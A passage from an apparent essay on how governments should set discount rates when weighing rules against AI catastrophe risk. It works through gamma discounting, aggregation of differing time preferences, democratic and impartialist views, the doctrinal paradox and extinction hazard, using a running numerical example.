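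| Years away | Forward rate, R(t) | Certainty-equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 200 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Weitzman rounded the forward rates into a schedule of 4% for the first five years, 3% up to year 25, 2% up to year 75, 1% up to year 300, and zero after that.

The long-run result depends on each person discounting at a constant rate. The American households surveyed in 1994 gave answers that implied a lower rate for lives saved further in the future. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) studies people who use hyperbolic discount factors of the form 1/(1 + ht), so their individual discount rates already fall with distance. If h is 1% for half of them and 5% for the other half, the group's value of h tends over time to about 1.7%,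 not to the lowest value of 1%. Impatient people keep some influence because a hyperbolic factor shrinks much more slowly than a constant-rate one.

Weitzman's survey does not explain why a government should average people's discount factors, but Gollier and Zeckhauser's *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2005) offers a reason. When people can trade with each other, the impatient consume more early on and the patient consume more later. The returns from an investment that pays off in a century will then go mostly to patient people, so it makes sense to evaluate the investment at close to their rate.

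In their model, the group's rate of pure time preference is an average of its members' rates, with more weight on those who better tolerate swings in their own consumption. Suppose Ana and Ben consume equal amounts at first, their total consumption is constant and η is 1 for both. Each person's weight is then their share of consumption. Ana's share grows just as her weight did under the formula for keeping the government consistent, and the group's rate falls from 3% to 2.2% after twenty years and 1.1% after a hundred. Averaging Ana's and Ben's discount factors equally gives the same forward rates.

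The group's discount rate can fall abruptly. In one of Gollier and Zeckhauser's examples, two people have discount rates of 5% and 20% and hardly mind swings in consumption. The impatient person consumes nearly everything at first and the patient person nearly everything later, so the group's rate drops from about 20% to about 5% around year nine. In general, the group's rate falls over time if people tolerate swings better as they get richer. Even a very patient person has no influence on the group's rate if they cannot tolerate any swings.

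Gollier and Zeckhauser also assume that people can share consumption efficiently and commit to a plan. Their reason for averaging is therefore weaker for AI catastrophe, which strikes everyone at once. A government can still average people's discount factors as a compromise, but it can't justify the average as the result of a mutually beneficial trade.

### Forecasts of one fact or different values

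Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, noticed that economists could have read Weitzman's question in two ways. Some may have forecast future interest rates, while others may have made an ethical judgment about how much later generations should count. The question asked what interest rate "should" apply, which allows both readings.

If the answers were forecasts of one true rate, averaging the discount factors overstates the uncertainty. The errors of many forecasters partly cancel, so the average of 2,160 forecasts is more reliable than a typical one. For independent and unbiased forecasts, Freeman and Groom obtain

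certainty-equivalent rate = m − ½ s² × t/n

where n is the number of forecasters. With s at 3% and n at 2,160, the rate falls by less than 0.01 percentage points over 400 years.

Economists read the same papers and make some of the same mistakes, so Freeman and Groom also tried treating the survey as no more informative than twelve independent forecasts. The certainty-equivalent rate for year 400 was then 72% of the short-term rate, against 32% under gamma discounting. They put the damage from a tonne of carbon at $15.93 with gamma discounting, $5.35 with twelve independent forecasts and $5.71 with a constant 4% rate. For decommissioning Britain's closed nuclear power stations, where the costs come sooner, the present value was only about a fifth higher with gamma discounting than with the twelve forecasts.

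If the answers were value judgments, asking more people would not remove the disagreement. The average factor could then fall as quickly as Weitzman found. But a government could instead adopt the median rate, as Geoffrey Heal has suggested, which would not fall with distance. Freeman and Groom add that even an ethical answer usually contains a forecast, for example of economic growth, so gamma discounting probably exaggerates the fall in that case too. The 2018 survey by Drupp and others asked about pure time preference separately from growth and returns, which makes it easier to treat values and forecasts differently.

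A government can also handle disagreement more cautiously than by averaging. Dong-Xuan and Bich propose evaluating a policy at every recommended rate and judging it by its worst result, with an adjustment that gives less influence to rates the government trusts less. If a government fully trusts both Ana's rate and Ben's, and judges the rule in the running example as a change from having no rule, it will reject the rule, because at Ben's 5% the expected benefit of 1.21 units is below the cost of 2. If it averaged their discount factors instead, the expected benefit would be 5.1 units and the rule would pass. Caution about discount rates can therefore leave a government less protected against a catastrophe.

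Methods other than Weitzman's average also support low long-run rates. Millner and Heal review several newer ways of combining people's ethical views and find that they all recommend very low rates for safe benefits in the distant future.

### Changed plans and new information

A falling schedule of discount rates doesn't always make a government break its promises. Arrow and colleagues call a decision time inconsistent only if the government would want to reverse it without having learned anything new. By that definition, whether a falling schedule leads to time-inconsistent decisions depends on why the rates fall.

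The averaging government promised a pause in AI development for year 20 and then dropped it. The pause would have given up 10 units of benefit in year 20 for 12.8 units in year 30. Now suppose that all citizens agree, but nobody will know until year 20 whether the return on capital is 1% or 5%. The averages are the same as before, so the government again plans a pause. If the return turns out to be 1%, it goes ahead. If the return turns out to be 5%, it has a good reason to cancel, because the later benefit is then worth only 7.8 units in year 20.

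The government would do even better to plan from the start to pause only if the return turns out to be 1%. That plan has an expected present value of 6.6 units, compared with 6.2 for pausing whatever happens, and both plans are consistent.

When people disagree about values, the government has nothing comparable to learn. Ana and Ben know each other's discount rates from the start, so their government has no such reason to drop the pause. Heal and Millner's *Discounting Under Disagreement* considers this problem for people with different rates who share consumption efficiently. The resulting plans are not time consistent, but they are "renegotiation proof", meaning that any later change would make somebody worse off and so could not get everyone's consent. This protects a plan that only unanimous agreement can change, but most legislatures can repeal a law by majority vote. A government can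 also turn ordinary uncertainty into inconsistency if it restarts the same discount rate schedule every year without having learned anything.

### How far the argument reaches for AI

The choice between a falling discount rate and a constant one hardly matters for deaths that an AI rule might prevent in the 2030s. If rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, a benefit ten years away gets a weight of 0.756, only 2% more than the 0.741 it gets at a constant 3%. The blog post *328. Weitzman discounting* (2019) recommends the method only for analyses that cover 100 years or more.

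The value of a long future is far more sensitive to the discount schedule. The running example measures welfare, so uncertainty about market returns and growth does not affect it. Its discount rate can fall with distance only because people disagree or are unsure about pure time preference. The next table shows the present value of the welfare lost if a catastrophe happens in ten years.

| Method | Years 10 to 50 | After year 50 | Total |
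|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 3% | 17.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Average of Ana's and Ben's discount factors | 20.2 | 31.1 | 51.3 |

Averaging the discount factors raises the value of the first forty years by about a sixth and quadruples the value of everything after that. With a catastrophe probability of 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the rule has an expected benefit of 1.2 units at a constant 3% discount rate and 2.6 units with the averaged factors. The rule costs 2 units, so it passes a cost-benefit test only with the averaged factors.

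This sensitivity is also a weakness, because many of the economists in the 2018 survey chose a rate of zero. If people who don't discount at all have even 1% of the weight in the average, the average discount factor never falls below 0.01, however distant the date. The endless flow therefore has infinite value for the whole group, and the views of a very small minority can justify almost any sacrifice to protect it. A government could avoid this by allowing for other causes of extinction, which would eventually end the flow, but its answer would then depend largely on how likely it assumed those causes to be.

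When a rule's benefits are in money, uncertainty about AI could make the schedule fall much sooner. In the survey, the median growth rate implied for 2030 was 17.1% in responses from Anthropic's staff and 5.4% in those from the public. Suppose each is equally likely to be the permanent rate, consumption grows as fast as output, η is 1 and there is no pure time preference. The certainty-equivalent rate would then fall from about 11% for immediate benefits to 9.6% for benefits ten years away and 7.6% for those thirty years away. Growth of 17% cannot reasonably be expected to last for ever, but a schedule based on two centuries of US interest rates leaves out this kind of uncertainty.

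Weitzman's argument also assumes that the benefit is small compared with the world economy and unrelated to which discount rate turns out to be right. Gollier's calculations suggest that the first condition is not very strict, since the ordinary method still works well for a loss of 15% of GDP that is sure to occur in 200 years, but extinction would be a far larger loss.

The second condition may fail even for smaller disasters, because fast AI progress could raise both interest rates and the danger. The expert panel's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is fast. Suppose the two are equally likely, and the interest rate is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is fast. Suppose also that a rule would prevent a fixed financial loss in year 100, which would otherwise occur with the panel's probabilities. Most of the expected loss falls in the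 case with the higher interest rate, so the right rate for discounting it is about 2.7%, instead of the 1.7% that would apply if the danger were the same in both cases.

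## Whose patience should count

An average of people's discount rates gives weight to every view, including any that are mistaken. Many philosophers think it is always a mistake to give later generations less weight, while some economists think a government should not be more patient than its citizens. In the running example, Ana and Ben agree about the risk but disagree about how much to discount the future. Ana discounts at 1% and accepts the rule, while Ben discounts at 5% and rejects it.

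### What public money could earn elsewhere

The climate economist William Nordhaus is the best-known defender of market interest rates. The case for them has three premises:

1. When people save and borrow, they show what return they require for waiting.
2. Money that a government spends on a project could have earned the market return elsewhere.
3. If a project earns less than that, the government could do more for later generations by investing the money and leaving them the proceeds.

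The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes the second premise as a comparison with a world without the project. At 5%, $1 million grows to about $12 million in fifty years, so a project that costs $1 million now and saves people $5 million at that date leaves them worse off than investing the money would. Nordhaus also thought it paternalistic to choose a lower rate on ethical grounds. In *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, Millner quotes Nordhaus's complaint that Nicholas Stern had taken "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner".

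The third premise is the weakest, since governments rarely set up the fund that would pay later generations. It fails completely for extinction, because nobody would be left to receive the money. Market returns still matter for choosing between ways of reducing the same risk. If the danger is decades away, money invested for ten years at 5% will buy about 1.6 times as much safety work as it would today.

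A different problem with the first premise is that people not yet born don't trade. Even among the living, markets offer little guidance about the distant future, because few governments sell bonds that last longer than thirty years. Millner and Heal describe how Stefano Giglio and colleagues got around this by comparing the prices of British and Singaporean homes sold outright with those of similar homes sold on very long leases. The difference shows what buyers will pay for the use of a home after the lease ends. It implies a discount rate of at most about 2.6% for benefits more than a century away, although property earned about 6% a year on average.

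Market interest rates also combine several factors. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) notes that a social discount rate reflects views about fairness between generations as well as expectations of returns and income growth. An analyst therefore can't infer Ana's or Ben's kind of patience from an interest rate.

Millner and Heal find a limited role for market prices. If markets are perfect, a small project that passes a cost-benefit test at market discount rates is worth doing even for a planner with quite different values, though a project that fails the test may also be worth doing.

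### Answering to the living

The democratic argument is that a government's authority comes from its present citizens, who are entitled to decide how much to leave to their descendants. An official who is more patient than they are is therefore imposing a personal taste. Stephen Marglin defended this position in 1963. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes a stronger version, in which democratic ideals require a government to discount the future as individuals do in their private decisions.

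Marglin did not go that far, because people may want to do more for posterity together than any of them would do alone. Suppose each of 1,000 citizens can give up $1 to provide later generations with $2, and values each dollar for posterity at one cent. A citizen who gives alone pays $1 for something they value at two cents. If a law makes everyone give, each citizen still pays $1, but posterity receives $2,000, which each citizen values at $20. A government that answers only to the living could therefore be more patient than the market.

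The obvious objection is that future generations have the most at stake but no vote. Millner and Heal call counting only present preferences a "tyranny of the present", and add that how people behave doesn't show how a society ought to treat others. A democrat can reply that present voters already speak for later generations to some extent, because parents care about their children, who will care about theirs. Voters can also repeal a policy that requires more sacrifice than they are willing to make. But this is a reason to persuade voters, and the democratic argument doesn't require them to be as impatient as Ben.

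### The date of a life

Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey, Derek Parfit and John Broome all argued that a government should not give welfare less weight because it comes later. Their reason is that suffering is bad because of what it is like for the person who suffers, which does not depend on the date. If a government should be impartial between the people its policies affect, it should have no pure time preference between generations. Stern applied this view to climate policy. Parfit compared discounting over time with discounting over distance, and pointed out that nobody thinks a harm matters less with each yard between us and the victim. One death today outweighs about 22,000 deaths in 200 years at Ben's rate, and about seven at Ana's.

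Critics reply that impartiality demands far too much of people alive now. Millner and Heal use a model in which each generation divides its wealth between consumption and investment. With a 5% return, an η of 2 and almost no pure time preference, the best plan is to invest 97.6% of wealth each year. Since wealth here means all capital, that amounts to saving about half of income. With an η of 1, however, the best plan approaches consuming nothing as pure time preference approaches zero. Every later generation would reason the same way, so nobody would ever enjoy the savings.

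An impartial planner who cares more about inequality asks the present generation to save less, because later generations will be richer. With an η of 4, such a planner would save only about a quarter of income. This reasoning doesn't work for extinction, which would leave no later generations to be richer. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the threatened flow of welfare in the running example is worth 990 units. Someone who gave the catastrophe a 10% probability would then accept a rule that sacrificed up to 99 units, which is as much welfare as everyone on earth enjoys in 99 years.

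Kenneth Arrow thought the conflict was real and that argument could not remove it. In a passage that Millner and Heal quote, he held that people have obligations to themselves as well as to everyone else. Someone who agrees might use a positive rate of time preference as a compromise between these obligations.

Parfit answered that a society worried about sacrifice should limit the sacrifice and go on counting later people in full. A law could, for example, cap the sacrifice any rule may require of people alive today. Limiting sacrifice and discounting future benefits lead to different decisions when protection requires little sacrifice. Suppose a measure requires a sacrifice of 1 unit now and prevents a loss of 1,000 units in 200 years. Ben's discount rate makes the benefit worth 0.05 units, so he rejects the measure even though the sacrifice is very small. Parfit's approach therefore seems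 better suited to the worry, but society must still decide how much sacrifice is too much.

A more technical objection comes from Peter Diamond, who proved in 1965 that no complete ranking of endless streams of welfare can meet three conditions at once: an improvement for any generation counts as an improvement, swapping the positions of a few generations doesn't matter, and small changes in welfare have small effects on the ranking. The problem disappears if humanity has a known last date, but the answer then depends heavily on that date. Without discounting, the flow in the running example is worth 990 units if humanity would otherwise last 1,000 years and almost a million if it would last a million years.

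### Asking every generation

Jackson and Yariv showed that a society that respects its members' unanimous preferences and uses a single constant discount rate must adopt one member's preferences. *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke, 2018) avoids this result by widening the group that has to agree. Under its principle, *intergenerational Pareto*, society must prefer a policy if everyone in the present and all later generations prefers it. This binds society less often than the usual principle does, so society can refuse if everyone alive today wants to use up a resource that their grandchildren will need.

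In Feng and Ke's model, each person lives for one period, cares about later generations as well as their own, and has a child with the same tastes and patience. They prove that society can give some weight to every person in every generation and still use a single constant discount rate, provided the rate is low enough. It has to be lower than the least patient person's rate if everyone values outcomes in the same way, and lower than the most patient person's if people's tastes differ enough.

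Suppose, for example, that generations are 25 years apart, that Ana and Ben want different things from public policy, and that society gives each of their tastes a weight of one half. Society's discount rate determines how much weight each taste should have in judging what happens to the next generation. Part of that weight comes from Ana and Ben's altruism, and the rest has to come from the next generation's own preferences.

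| Society's rate | Whose tastes | Weight needed | Supplied by present altruism | Left for the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Ana's | 0.236 | 0.389 | −0.153 |
| 3% | Ben's | 0.236 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| 0.5% | Ana's | 0.441 | 0.389 | 0.052 |
| 0.5% | Ben's | 0.441 | 0.143 | 0.298 |

At 3%, Ana cares more about the next generation than society wants to. Society could correct for this only by giving her successor a negative weight, which would mean treating that person's gains as losses. The same is true at every rate above 1%. If Ana and Ben had the same tastes, society could give Ana less weight and let Ben's impatience offset her patience.

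If people's discount rates fall as benefits get further away, the theorem depends on their *long-run discounting*, the rate at which they discount benefits in the far future, and it applies only if the time horizon is long enough. It also makes society's discount rate very sensitive to its most patient member. If one person's long-run rate is zero, society can't use any positive rate over a long enough horizon, however many people disagree. But when tastes differ only slightly, a society that uses a higher rate will overrule unanimous preferences only in close cases.

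The result depends on altruism towards descendants. If people cared only about their own generation, the "supplied by present altruism" column would contain only zeros, and society could use any rate. Feng and Ke mention economists, including Peter Hammond and James Mirrlees, who would leave altruism out of the calculation. One reason is that including it counts later generations' consumption more than once. Suppose three generations get equal weight, and each cares half as much about the next generation's consumption as about its own, and a quarter as much about the one after. The first generation's consumption then has a total weight of 1, the second's 1.5 and the third's 1.75, because parents and grandparents add their concern to that of the people affected. Someone who thinks each person's welfare should count only once will reject altruism as a reason for extra patience.

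Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The Social Discount Rate*, reach a similar conclusion without bringing in future generations. They argue that people's choices show how they feel about the future but not about the past. Suppose a woman of 30 cares half as much about her consumption at 60 as at 30, and when she is 60 she cares half as much about her consumption at 30 as at 60. Only her preferences at 30 affect what she saves, since at 60 she can't change the past. A planner who gave both sets of preferences equal weight would treat the two dates equally and be more patient than her savings suggest. Caplin and Leahy conclude that using market rates to respect private preferences "rests on faith, not on logic".

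Both papers find that a planner should be more patient than the people choosing now, because later opinions count too. Caplin and Leahy's result requires people to care somewhat about their own past, and no choice could reveal how much they care. In Feng and Ke's model, people ignore the past entirely. Their theorem also covers a society whose members disagree, whereas earlier work had usually assumed one typical person per generation.

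### Planners who might change their minds

Millner (2020), in *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, models planners who each keep a personal view about discounting but accept that they may later adopt another of the views, and who take that possibility into account now. Millner does not combine their views, yet all such planners agree on the long-run discount rate.

Suppose Ana and Ben each see a 2.5% chance every year of switching to the other's view, which is about one change of mind every 40 years. Ana's valuation of a plan is then

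this year's welfare + 0.990 × (97.5% of next year's valuation by Ana's view + 2.5% of next year's valuation by Ben's view)

Ben's valuation has the same form, with a discount factor of 0.951 and the two views swapped. Applying the formula year after year mixes the two views. By year 100 there have been so many chances to switch that each person's starting view hardly affects how quickly the value of later benefits falls. The table shows the yearly rate at which each would discount a benefit back to today.

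| Years away | Ana's rate | Ben's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 1.4% | 4.6% |
| 30 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 200 | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Limit | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Ana still gives a benefit in year 100 about twice as much weight as Ben does, but she would give it 55 times as much if switching were impossible. In the running example, the threatened future is now worth about 41 units to Ana and 22 to Ben, so at a 10% risk the rule's expected benefit is 4.1 units for her and 2.2 for him. Both figures exceed the cost of 2, so Ben now accepts the rule.

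In the earlier version of the paper, Millner applied the method to survey answers from 173 economists. Even if each economist put 90% of the weight on their own view from one year to the next, the range of discount rates they recommended for benefits more than fifty years away shrank by more than a factor of eight.

The agreed rate depends on how open-minded the planners are. If Ana and Ben saw only a 0.1% chance of switching each year, they would converge on about 1.1%. If they saw a 50% chance, they would converge on 3%. People who disagree about discounting may well also disagree about how likely they are to switch.

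Committed believers in impartiality would also reject the starting point of Millner's argument. If Ana thinks that discounting later generations is a form of prejudice, she has no reason to give it weight now just because she may come to share it. A democrat might object that officials should follow the citizens' views, whatever the officials may one day think. The argument works best for someone who finds the question hard and expects any change of mind to come from a better argument, not from age or fashion.

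### People who may never exist

Feng and Ke's principle depends on what later generations prefer, so it assumes that they will exist. That assumption is reasonable for a long-lived pollutant. Millner and Heal give the example of a nuclear power station across the bay from Cape Town, a city of four million, which keeps its most dangerous waste in cooling ponds. Whatever South Africa does with the waste, people will probably be living nearby in 300 years, and its choice will leave them better or worse off. But if AI causes human extinction, no later generation will exist to be made worse off.

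Some people conclude that extinction is bad only for those alive when it happens. On this view, a person who never exists loses nothing and has no complaint, so a government should count only existing people (and perhaps those who will exist whatever it does). On the impersonal view, a future full of good lives is better than an empty one, even if nobody would exist to be worse off in the empty one.

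Pure time preference is a poor stand-in for either view. A 5% rate discounts the old age of a child alive today, yet still gives some weight to people born in 2100. The next table therefore separates the two questions. It assumes that people alive today receive all the welfare at first and that their share falls steadily to zero over 80 years. The last two columns give the lowest catastrophe probability at which the rule is worth its cost.

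| Discount rate | Value lost, counting everyone | Value lost, counting only people alive now | Lowest probability, everyone | Lowest probability, people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No finite value | 30.6 | Any above zero | 6.5% |
| 1% | 90.5 | 22.2 | 2.2% | 9.0% |
| 5% | 12.1 | 7.7 | 16.5% | 26.1% |

If only existing people count, patience matters much less, and a zero discount rate no longer justifies unlimited sacrifice. Ana would still accept the rule at her own rate, but only narrowly. Chen, who puts the probability at 0.5%, would reject it even without discounting.

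Counting only existing people can mean ignoring harm to future generations. Parfit noticed that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so that after a few generations entirely different people exist. People harmed by a nuclear waste leak in 300 years may therefore owe their existence to the policy that caused it. Anyone who concludes that these victims have no complaint would have to ignore the leak, which few people would accept. Comparing how well off people are in each outcome, whoever they turn out to be, avoids this problem. But that comparison requires future people in both outcomes, so it doesn't work when one outcome is extinction.

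Parfit also asked readers to compare peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also destroy everything humanity might have gone on to do. Someone who counts only existing people has to say that the difference between peace and the first war is far greater.

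The impersonal view seems to give people a reason to have more children simply because the children would be happy, and many people see no such reason. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, point out that many people also don't regard the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. A government that treated it as one would demand extreme sacrifices from the living for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if they count only the present generation, since billions of people could die.

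They also allow for citizens who want humanity to survive for its own sake. A government can count what present people are willing to pay for this, for example by funding refuges that would help civilisation recover. This fits the democratic argument, but it makes the protection of future people depend on how much people alive today care.

### Why experts have less authority here

A government has some reason to defer about probabilities to the experts who are better at forecasting AI progress and smaller accidents, because their forecasts can be checked against events. But nothing that happens in the next ten years could show that a pure time preference of 1% was right and 5% wrong.

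Economists disagree about the social discount rate as much as anyone. Millner and Heal take two pairs of values for δ and η from the extremes of the survey by Drupp and others, and assume growth of 2%. One pair makes $1 million in a hundred years worth $1 million today, and the other makes it worth $2. Millner and Heal doubt that any of these economists has made an elementary mistake. *Marginal Revolution's How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018) quotes the survey's finding that the economists wanted ethical considerations to carry more weight than factual ones in setting the rate. Training in economics gives them no special authority on the ethical considerations.

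Experts can still show people what their views imply. Ben may not have realised that he was treating one death today as worse than 22,000 deaths in 200 years, and he may want to lower his rate once he does. If he understands this and still prefers 5%, an economist can argue with him but has no evidence that would prove him wrong. A law is therefore easier to defend if the legislature, rather than the experts who estimate the risk, sets the rate of pure time preference and decides whether people who may never exist count.

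## When people differ in belief and patience at once

If experts estimate the risk from AI and a legislature sets the discount rate, the government can end up with a rule that most citizens oppose. This can happen even if most citizens agree with the experts about the risk and most agree with the legislature about the rate. An example with three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, shows how.

### Two majorities for the reasons and one against the rule

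| Citizen | Is the risk 10%? | Is 1% the right discount rate? | Is the rule worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three agree that a risk of 10% and a rate of 1% would justify the rule, because its expected benefit would then be 9.05 units and its cost is 2. Two of them accept the 10% risk and two accept the 1% rate, but only Ana accepts both, so only she wants the rule.

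Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*, because it can also happen in court. Suppose a defendant is liable only if a contract was valid and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks both are true, another thinks only that the contract was valid, and a third thinks only that the defendant broke it. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority would also find the defendant not liable. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally that no voting procedure can guarantee consistent answers to connected questions if it allows people to hold any consistent set of views, treats everyone alike and settles each question in the same way, using only people's answers to that question.

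To resolve this, a government can vote on the premises and accept whatever follows, in which case it adopts the rule, or vote on the policy and ignore the premises, in which case it rejects the rule.

Voting on premises gives a regulator reasons it can publish and apply to the next case, but it also gives people a reason to misstate their beliefs. If Ben falsely puts the risk at 0.5%, most votes go against the 10% figure and the rule he opposes fails. He has no reason to lie in a direct vote on the rule. But a direct vote ignores how much people think is at stake. By their own estimates, the rule would leave Ana 7.05 units better off, Ben 0.79 worse off and Chen 1.55 worse off. The average expected benefit is 3.57 units, so the rule passes a cost-benefit test that adds up these estimates, although it loses the vote.

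An agency that decides many similar cases probably needs fixed premises about risk and patience, or its decisions will contradict one another. A legislature deciding once whether to cap AI development can vote on the cap itself, and that vote is better evidence of what citizens want than separate votes on risk and patience.

### What separate surveys miss

Now suppose that Ben and Chen, who both reject the rule, are the only citizens. The government surveys their beliefs and their patience separately. Their average catastrophe probability is 5.25%, and they value the threatened future at 12.1 and 90.5 units, an average of 51.3. Multiplying the two averages gives an expected benefit of 2.69 units, so the government adopts the rule even though both oppose it.

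The average of Ben's and Chen's own estimates is only 0.83. The difference is the *covariance* between probability and valuation, which is positive when people who give the catastrophe a higher probability also tend to value the future more, and negative when they tend to value it less:

average benefit = average probability × average valuation + covariance

Here the covariance is −1.86, because Ben is worried but impatient and Chen is patient but unworried. (The same arithmetic led a government that averaged Dana's and Emil's beliefs and values to deploy a system they both opposed.)

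If we replace Ben and Chen with Ana and an impatient sceptic, who puts the risk at 0.5% and discounts at 5%, the surveys give the same results as before. The risk estimates are still 10% and 0.5%, and the discount rates are still 1% and 5%. But the covariance is now +1.86, and the average benefit is 4.55 units, more than five times as high as for Ben and Chen.

In a large population split evenly on both questions, the average benefit exceeds the cost if at least 31% of the worried half are also patient. At 31%, people who are both worried and patient make up only about 16% of the population, and nobody else would vote for the rule. The separate surveys therefore can't predict the result of a cost-benefit test or the size of the vote. A pollster would have to ask the same people about both traits, or ask them directly how much they would give up for the rule.

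### How danger enters the discount rate

Even a survey that asks the same people about both traits could mislead, because a belief about extinction can look like impatience. Suppose humanity faces a constant yearly *hazard*, h, of extinction. The chance of surviving for t years is e^(−ht), and a benefit at that date is worth nothing if nobody survives to enjoy it. Its discount factor is therefore

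e^(−δt) × e^(−ht) = e^(−(δ + h)t)

A hazard of h a year adds h to the rate of pure time preference, δ. Ana's 10% probability over ten years equals a hazard of about 1.05% a year, and Chen's 0.5% equals about 0.05%. Both have a pure time preference of 1%, so if they expect these dangers to continue, Ana should discount the benefits of a new flood barrier at 2.05% and Chen at 1.05%. A pollster who asked them about flood barriers would wrongly conclude that Ana is less patient. Many such answers would make worried people look impatient and give the covariance a misleading negative sign.

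In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) assume that humanity has a constant chance M of dying out each year and that each person has a constant chance m of dying from other causes. People in the model discount the future only because of these two dangers. A selfish person discounts for both, since either would prevent them from enjoying a postponed pleasure. Someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves can ignore m if births replace deaths, because someone in the family will still be there to benefit, but they still discount for M because extinction would leave no descendants.

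Growiec and Prettner also consider people who care about descendants only to the extent that they share genes. A child carries about half of each parent's genes, so a birth makes up for only part of the loss from a death. The table assumes a constant population, an M of 1% and an m of 2%, and halves the effect of m to account for shared genes.

| What the person cares about | Yearly discount factor | Discount rate |
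|---|---|---|
| Only their own life | (1 − M)(1 − m) | About 3% |
| Descendants, through shared genes | (1 − M)(1 − m)^½ | About 2% |
| Descendants as much as themselves | 1 − M | 1% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to believe extinction is more likely will become less patient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. They allow an exception if people believe that a particular measure, such as a pause in developing dangerous AI, would lower the hazard.

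That exception covers most of the case for regulating AI. The model derives how people discount but leaves out the decision about how much to spend on prevention, which the next table adds. The table assumes 1 unit of welfare a year and a pure time preference of 1%, and shows how much three kinds of measure would add to the value of the future.

| Yearly hazard | Value of the future | Gain from cutting the hazard by 0.1 points | Gain from halving it | Gain from removing it |
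|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 83.3 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 16.7 |
| 1% | 50.0 | 2.6 | 16.7 | 50.0 |
| 3% | 25.0 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 75.0 |

The paradox holds for a measure that removes a small, fixed amount of the hazard, because whatever it saves is likely to be lost to the hazard that remains. It doesn't hold for removing the whole hazard, since doing so becomes more valuable as the hazard grows. The value of halving the hazard rises until the hazard reaches about 1.4% a year, then slowly falls. A worried person may therefore have less reason than a calm one to support a minor safety rule, but more reason to support a strict one.

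The table also shows how to avoid counting the danger twice. An analyst can value the future with the rule at the lower discount rate, value the future without it at the higher rate, and subtract. If the rule removes a 1% hazard, its benefit is 100 minus 50, or 50. The analyst would count the danger twice by adding the hazard to the discount rate and also multiplying by the catastrophe probability. Doing this with Ana's numbers would raise her discount rate from 1% to 2.05% and cut the rule's expected benefit from 9.05 units to about 4.0. The danger from AI would then wrongly lower the estimated value of preventing it. The lower figure would be right only if the extra 1.05% came from a danger the rule doesn't affect, such as nuclear war.

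### Beliefs in a group that can share risks

*Whom should we believe?* (Gollier 2007) studies how a group should combine its members' beliefs when they disagree about probabilities but share gains and losses efficiently. Someone fully insured by the others has nothing at stake, so their beliefs should not affect the group's decision. More generally, each person's beliefs count in proportion to the share of the risk they bear.

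Efficient sharing gives more of the risk to people with a higher *risk tolerance*, T, which measures how readily someone accepts a gamble. Person i's weight is wᵢ = Tᵢ/(T₁ + T₂ + …), and the group's probability, P, follows the rule

change in ln P = w₁ × change in ln p₁ + w₂ × change in ln p₂ + …

For small changes, a change in the logarithm is a percentage change. Suppose Ana thinks the second of two events is 1% more likely than the first, and everyone else thinks they are equally likely. If she bears a quarter of the group's risk, the group should treat the second event as 0.25% more likely than the first.

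In general, the group's probability also depends on how rich the group is, so it can't be separated from the group's values, much as in the theorems on merging beliefs. Gollier shows that the separation works only if each person's risk tolerance rises with consumption along a straight line, and these lines all have the same slope. One such case is when everyone has the same constant η, as in the Ramsey rule. With equal weights on two people's interests, the group's probability for each event is then proportional to

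(p₁^(1/η) + p₂^(1/η))^η

For Ana's 10% and Chen's 0.5%, this gives the following results, after rescaling the chances of catastrophe and no catastrophe to add up to one.

| η | Group's catastrophe probability |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 5.25% |
| 2 | 3.8% |
| Very large | 2.3% |

An η of 1 gives the arithmetic average, and a very large η gives the geometric average. A group that shares risks therefore has an economic reason to choose one pooling formula over another, regardless of who is the better forecaster.

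Disagreement can also raise or lower the group's probability. In Gollier's example, Mr Jones puts the chance of a flood at 1% and of an earthquake at 0.5%, while Mrs Jones puts them at 4% and 8%. The geometric average is 2% for both events, but the couple disagrees more about the earthquake. If people become more willing to gamble a given sum as they get richer, the couple should use a higher probability for the earthquake than for the flood. With an η of 2, the figures are 3.2% and 2.3%. In the 2006 draft of the paper, Gollier contrasts this with a result by Hal Varian, who held the arithmetic average fixed instead. If the earthquake estimates were 0.5% and 4.5%, both events would have an arithmetic average of 2.5%, but the couple should use 2.0% for the earthquake, which is lower than the 2.3% for the flood. So unusually wide disagreement about AI is not in itself a reason for a higher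 or lower official probability.

Sharing risks, like the earlier bets between Ana and Chen, works only if people survive to pay each other. These formulas could therefore apply to a financial crash caused by AI, but not to extinction.

### Adding differences in patience

Jouini, Marin and Napp (2010), in *Discounting and divergence of opinion*, let people disagree about economic growth and differ in patience too. They also assume that people can trade freely. Rewritten so that η has the same meaning as in the Ramsey rule (they use the letter for its inverse), their formula for the short-term discount rate is

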